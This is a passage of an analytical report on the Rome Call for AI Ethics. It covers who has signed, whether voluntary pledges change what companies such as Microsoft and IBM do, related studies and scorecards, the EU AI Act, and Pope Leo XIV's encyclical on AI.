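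The signatures do more to extend the Call's reach. Churches, mosques and religious schools talk to people who will never read a company's AI principles, and the Call has begun to circulate among them. *AI Thematic Dialogue summary* (2026), from the international interfaith network Religions for Peace, presents the six principles for discussion and traces them to the Hiroshima meeting. Its wording mostly follows the stricter summary on the Call's website, which says AI systems must be "understandable to all". An AFP report carried by SpaceDaily also relied on the website summary for its account of what signatories agree to. Many people who learn of the Call this way will therefore think the companies promised more than is in the text the first signatories signed.

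Two agreements extended the same network in 2026. The first is with the UN-mandated University for Peace. The RenAIssance Foundation's *Peace and AI* (2026) reports that it came into force on 1 February for three years, and that the foundation's secretary general, Andrea Ciucci, presented it in Rome on 14 March. It provides for joint postgraduate teaching, research exchanges and publications, but each programme needs its own further agreement. Ciucci also announced a master's programme on peace, AI, ethics and interreligious dialogue.

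The second agreement is a memorandum on the ethics of AI, which the Academy and the Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace signed on 16 November 2026. The Forum had already helped to organise both the 2023 Vatican ceremony and the Hiroshima meeting, although the RenAIssance Foundation announced the memorandum as "a new partnership". Aletihad's *Abu Dhabi Forum for Peace, Vatican’s Pontifical Academy for Life discuss cooperation* (2026) reports that Al Mahfoudh bin Bayyah was at the Vatican in June for talks on AI. Both 2026 documents plan cooperation between institutions, and neither adds a signatory to the Call.

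### Which companies have joined

Three large technology companies have joined Microsoft and IBM as signatories. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, joined on 24 April 2024. Its chief executive, Chuck Robbins, signed after an audience with Pope Francis. The chip designer Qualcomm followed on 13 June 2025. The business software company Salesforce joined on 27 October 2025, represented by its president and chief legal officer, Sabastian Niles.

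Cisco and Salesforce presented joining as a continuation of what they already did. In the Holy See Press Office's *Cisco signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2024), Robbins says the principles "align with Cisco's core belief" about trust in technology. In the RenAIssance Foundation's *Salesforce signs the Rome Call for AI Ethics* (2025), Niles speaks of deepening an existing commitment. Neither announcement lists the concrete commitments that joining requires, or names a product or practice the company would change.

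Smaller organisations join with less ceremony. The newest civil society names that the RenAIssance Foundation posted between October 2025 and January 2026 include the Ursuline Academy (a Dallas school) and the Imam Mahdi Association of Marjaeya (a Muslim association). A single school probably could not give the "decisive acceleration" sought in the joining terms, so the foundation seems to apply them generously.

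The foundation's announcements give no total number of signatories, and the Cisco announcement refers only to "countless universities". Adding the signings described here to those of 2020 gives a minimum count.

| Type | Minimum | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Large technology companies | 5 | Microsoft, IBM, Cisco, Qualcomm, Salesforce |
| Governments and UN agencies | 2 | Italy's innovation ministry, FAO |
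| Universities | 8 | The Notre Dame group |
| Religious leaders and bodies | 21 | The Academy, two in January 2023, Welby, sixteen at Hiroshima, the Canadian church group |
| Other civil society organisations | 5 | Names posted from October 2025 to January 2026 |

The true figures for universities and civil society are almost certainly higher.

Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic have almost certainly not signed. None of them appears in the announcements. The Salesforce release listed Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and Qualcomm as the technology leaders that had already signed, and in early December 2026 Salesforce was still the latest company in the foundation's news. Another company could in theory have joined without publicity, but the foundation offers visibility as a benefit of joining and would be unlikely to keep such a signature quiet. Of the five large companies that have signed, Microsoft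 and IBM develop general-purpose AI models, while Cisco, Qualcomm and Salesforce are better known for the equipment, chips and business software through which other people use AI. The Call therefore lacks most of the companies that build the leading chatbots, including Anthropic, even though Anthropic has its own contacts with the Vatican.

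## Whether signing changes what signatories do

A company could sign the Call to improve its reputation or hold off regulation without changing its conduct. Critics call this ethics washing, a term that most people now know, as the Oxford philosopher Edward Harcourt notes in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026). Outsiders may suspect a company of ethics washing, but it is hard to prove because they rarely know what the company would have done without the pledge.

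### The sceptic's argument

A sceptic can argue that a pledge with no court behind it changes conduct directly only under three conditions:

- The pledge is definite enough that a signatory could clearly break it.
- It asks for more than the signatory was already doing.
- Other people can see a breach, and the signatory pays for it.

Most of the Call's principles are too general for anyone to prove a breach, but the chapters before them contain some rules specific enough to test. For example, a company whose chatbot told customers it was human would plainly violate the rule that people must know when they are dealing with a machine.

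The Call also required little change from its first corporate signatories, whose own principles already covered nearly the same points. When IBM reaffirmed its support at Hiroshima in 2024, it cited its AI Ethics Board and principles it had published in 2018, two years before signing. In a press release from FAO (2021) for the Call's first anniversary, Darío Gil, then director of IBM Research, listed IBM's risk assessments, staff training and open-source tools, but did not credit the Call with any of them. A church or university with no AI principles of its own might have more to change, but it has less influence over how AI systems behave.

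Signatories' reports are not public, and no signatory is publicly known to have lost its membership. The main penalty left is embarrassment, which depends on a journalist noticing. Praising ethics is also easy. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI, published in May 2026, demanded that regulation constrain private companies, and CEPA's *AI Confesses Without Penance* reports that many in Silicon Valley endorsed the encyclical's recommendations. If people in the industry can endorse a demand for binding rules, a company can easily sign the Rome Call, which is milder.

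Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, argues against AI principles in general. He calls them meaningless because they are contested or incoherent, toothless because nothing happens to those who ignore them, and isolated because the industry and the education system around them largely ignore ethics. The complaint about isolation goes beyond the three conditions. Even a precise principle won't do much if the engineers have never discussed it and their promotion depends on releasing products quickly.

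Defenders of guidelines have replied in print that Munn's criticism is fair to some documents, but that he picked his examples selectively and that some guidelines already include the remedies he proposes. They think guidelines are at an early stage and can be fixed. This seems right about guidelines in general, but it is a weaker defense of the Call, because the Hiroshima addendum gave outsiders no way to check on signatories.

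### How a pledge might work indirectly

The better defence of the Call is that other people can use it to put pressure on signatories, even those who signed insincerely. An engineer who objects to a project can remind managers that the company's president signed a document against exploiting vulnerable people. A Catholic hospital buying software can ask the seller how it meets the six principles. If the hospital writes the answer into the contract, a court could enforce it.

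Voluntary principles can also influence later laws. For example, the preamble to the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, refers to seven non-binding principles that an EU expert group published in 2019. That group did not write the Call, and the Act does not cite it, but the Call says that some uses of AI need legal regulation. A company that signed it would find it awkward to oppose all regulation afterwards.

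A company that signs the pledge can cite it to legislators as a reason to delay regulation as well as a reason to pass it. Kahn noted in 2020 that critics had accused the Partnership on AI, to which both Microsoft and IBM belonged, of using its influence to weaken government regulation.

These indirect effects are all plausible but hard to detect. If an engineer won an argument inside Microsoft by citing the Call, outsiders would probably never hear about it. The best available check is to look at what signatories did and the reasons they gave.

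### What Microsoft and IBM did after signing

The most promising case involves facial recognition, the only technology that the Call singles out for regulation. Within four months of the signing, two signatories limited their sales of it. On 8 June 2020 IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to members of Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition software. Three days later Brad Smith, who had signed the Call for Microsoft, said the company would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law grounded in human rights.

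However, the announcements came during protests across the United States against racist policing, after a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd on 25 May. Krishna's letter cited IBM's own Principles for Trust and Transparency. Amazon, which had not signed the Call, announced a one-year pause on police use of its facial recognition on 10 June, between IBM's announcement and Microsoft's. Amazon did much the same thing as the signatories in the same week, so the protests explain the announcements better than the signatures do. Microsoft had also taken a position before it signed. Kahn reported on the day of the ceremony that the company had said it would never sell the technology for government surveillance.

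IBM's promise in its 2020 letter also turned out to be narrower than it sounded. In August 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million with the British government for a biometrics system that would include facial recognition. IBM replied that the system was not "general-purpose" facial recognition and that the company still opposed mass surveillance. The Call does not prohibit selling facial recognition technology, so it does not settle whether IBM's reading of its letter is fair.

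Microsoft went further on a related technology when it announced on 21 June 2022 that it would retire tools that claimed to infer a person's emotional state, gender or age from a photograph of their face. It cited privacy concerns and the lack of expert agreement on what "emotions" are and whether facial expressions reliably reveal them. The decision restricted a product that customers were using, and it fits the Call's principles of reliability and privacy. But Microsoft presented it as part of its own Responsible AI Standard, an internal rulebook far more detailed than the Call.

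In March 2023, the technology newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft, a signatory of the Call, had laid off its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 job cuts. The team, which helped product designers put the company's principles into practice, had already shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven. Its work was close to what the Call means by "ethics by design", but signing did not stop Microsoft from cutting it. The layoffs do not show that Microsoft gave up on AI ethics, since it kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets the company's rules, and said it had been investing more in such work overall.

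### What customers run on a signatory's cloud

Kahn noticed a gap in the Call on the day of the signing. Microsoft and IBM rent out computing power, which customers can use to run AI software they built themselves or bought elsewhere. John Kelly of IBM told the audience in Rome that the company did not hand its technology to anyone who would pay, but neither company had said whether it would police what customers ran on its cloud.

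This became a practical problem for Microsoft in 2025. In May, the company said a review had found no evidence that its technology was being used to harm people in Gaza, but admitted that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. On 6 August the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft then opened a second review. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry.

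Smith based the decision on Microsoft's standard terms of service, which prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. He said the company had insisted on this rule for more than two decades, which would make it much older than the Call. He also said that, to protect the customer's privacy, Microsoft had worked from its own business records and had not read the customer's data.

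The case suggests that a provider can police its cloud to some extent if someone gives it a reason to look. Here journalists gave Microsoft a reason, and its employees had been protesting for months. Defenders of pledges have this kind of pressure in mind, but Microsoft's terms of service gave the protesters a more precise standard than the Call did, and a contract let the company cut off the customer. The Call's privacy principle mentions only "users", so it might not have covered the people whose phone calls the unit recorded.

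### FAO and the Italian government

There is less evidence to examine for the two public signatories. In FAO's anniversary press release, director-general Qu Dongyu said that the agency used "ethical AI" in its work and was fully committed to the Call, but he named no system that FAO had changed, rejected or tested against the principles.

Italy has since passed an AI law, which took effect in October 2025. It adds national rules to the EU's AI Act, including prison sentences for spreading harmful deepfakes. Paola Pisano, who signed the Call as innovation minister, left office in February 2021, and a later government of different parties proposed the law. If the Call influenced Italian policy, it was more likely through Paolo Benanti, who has advised that government, than through Pisano's signature.

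### An experiment and a scorecard

Studies of similar promises are more informative than the history of any one signatory because they can compare many people or companies. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body for computing. They gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions at work. Telling some participants to consider the code had no observable effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

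The experiment is old, and it measured what people said they would do just after being pointed to a code. A company that signs the Call could also change its rules, budgets or staff, which an individual reader of a code can't do. The result still counts against the hope that principles work simply because engineers know about them. Never Work in Theory (2022) describes a follow-up analysis, which found that participants who knew a news story about a bad practice were less likely to say they would engage in it. The sample was very small, so this is only weak evidence, but it fits what happened with Microsoft's cloud.

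The closest comparison to the Call is a set of eight promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023, on matters such as testing models for dangerous abilities, labelling AI-made content and reporting on safety. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. Two researchers worked out each of the 480 scores separately. They agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

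The average score was 53%. Six of the companies matter most for comparison with the Call:

| Company | Score on White House commitments | Signed the Call |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | No |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | No |
| Google | 76.7% | No |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | February 2020 |
| IBM | 53.3% | February 2020 |
| Salesforce | 50.0% | October 2025, after the scoring |

Three companies outside the Call scored higher than either of its early signatories. This comparison gives no sign of a benefit from signing, but it includes only two signatories, which is too few to show that the Call has no effect.

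The pattern of the scores supports the sceptic more directly. Every company reported what its models could do, which Wang and colleagues point out is also good advertising. None met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology. Eleven of the 16, including IBM and Salesforce, scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing mostly showed which companies were already doing these things.

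The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its model weights but doesn't say so gets no credit for it. The scores can also be too high, because companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the indicators on labelling them. And a high score doesn't show that a company acted because of its promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making commitments, partly to clarify whether the commitments changed anything.

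The White House commitments were vague enough that trained researchers disagreed about a quarter of the scores. The Call would be harder to score, because turning "AI systems must be able to work reliably" into a yes-or-no question would take a good deal of interpretation.

### What binding law adds

The EU's AI Act differs from the Call on all three of the sceptic's conditions. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from companies that provide general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine for these companies is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Microsoft's revenue was about $282 billion in the year to June 2025, so 3% would be roughly $8.5 billion. The Act also applies to companies that never signed the Call, including Google and OpenAI, if they offer their models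 in the EU.

Microsoft voluntarily withdrew its emotion recognition tools in 2022 and could bring them back. By contrast, since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer in the EU cannot avoid the ban by switching to a supplier with looser principles.

The law also has gaps. The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it probably would not have settled the Unit 8200 case, whereas Microsoft's contract did. The Act's powers over general-purpose models are also only four months old. Wang and colleagues caution that there is still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better, because most of the policies are so recent.

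Research on algorethics, the Call's central idea, also points towards law. *Beyond Algorethics* (Machidon, 2025) examines recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on YouTube or TikTok, and concludes that algorethics is necessary but inadequate. These systems reduce a person to measurable behaviour, and platforms tend to put keeping people's attention ahead of their well-being. An engineer could remove a bias from such a system without fixing either problem. Machidon therefore wants legal accountability and education alongside better design, though he notes that enforcing the EU's existing rules for large platforms remains difficult.

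### Where the Vatican now puts the weight

Leo XIV (2026) made AI the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a letter that carries far more authority in the Church than the Call. He signed it on 15 May 2026 and published it ten days later. The main passage on governing AI is in the third chapter, *Technology and Dominance*, where Leo writes that "it is not enough to invoke ethics in the abstract" and asks for robust law, independent oversight, informed users and politicians who accept their responsibility.

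The criticism clearly applies to voluntary codes, though he does not mention them by name in the chapter. His account of accountability is also fuller than the Call's, because it requires that people be able to identify who answers for a decision, challenge it and obtain a remedy for any harm. He adds that even a more moral AI is inadequate if a few people decide what counts as moral, an objection that better principles could not meet. A company could follow algorethics perfectly without the public having had any say in the values it chose.

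The chapter's notes cite several Church documents on AI, including a 2025 doctrinal note and Francis's speech to the G7, but not the Call. The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology* reports that the encyclical "formally supersedes" the Call. Nothing in the chapter supports this, and the Academy does not treat the Call as obsolete. On the day the encyclical came out, the Academy's president, Renzo Pegoraro, told a conference that the Call "finds very strong confirmation today", according to Rome Call for AI Ethics' *AI cannot decide on its own what is right and human* (2026). The two texts also serve different purposes, since an encyclical is Church teaching and the Call is a set of promises that outsiders can sign.

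In *The Pope Should Have Gone Further on AI*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) welcomed the encyclical but argued that society has to move beyond moral exhortation to specific policies, such as antitrust enforcement, rules for autonomous weapons and public investment in AI that helps workers instead of replacing them.

Leo has since taken the subject to people who write laws and build AI. In August he spoke to the International Catholic Legislators Network, whose annual meeting was about AI and human dignity (Leo XIV 2026, *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV*). His October speech on the need for institutions was to scientists, at a meeting the Academy organised with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* quotes him as asking in particular for "effective international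 institutions". The Academy launched the Call, so this request from the head of its Church is close to an admission that collecting more signatures will not be enough.

The Vatican has created one new institution itself, a commission on AI that Leo approved in May 2026. It brings together seven Vatican bodies, including the Academy, but it isn't the kind of institution he described. The Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, which coordinates the commission for the first year, says in its announcement, *Pope Leo XIV*, that members will share their work, consult experts, help local churches and discuss how the Holy See itself uses AI. The announcement gives the commission no power to inspect companies and no role in checking whether the Call's signatories keep their promises.
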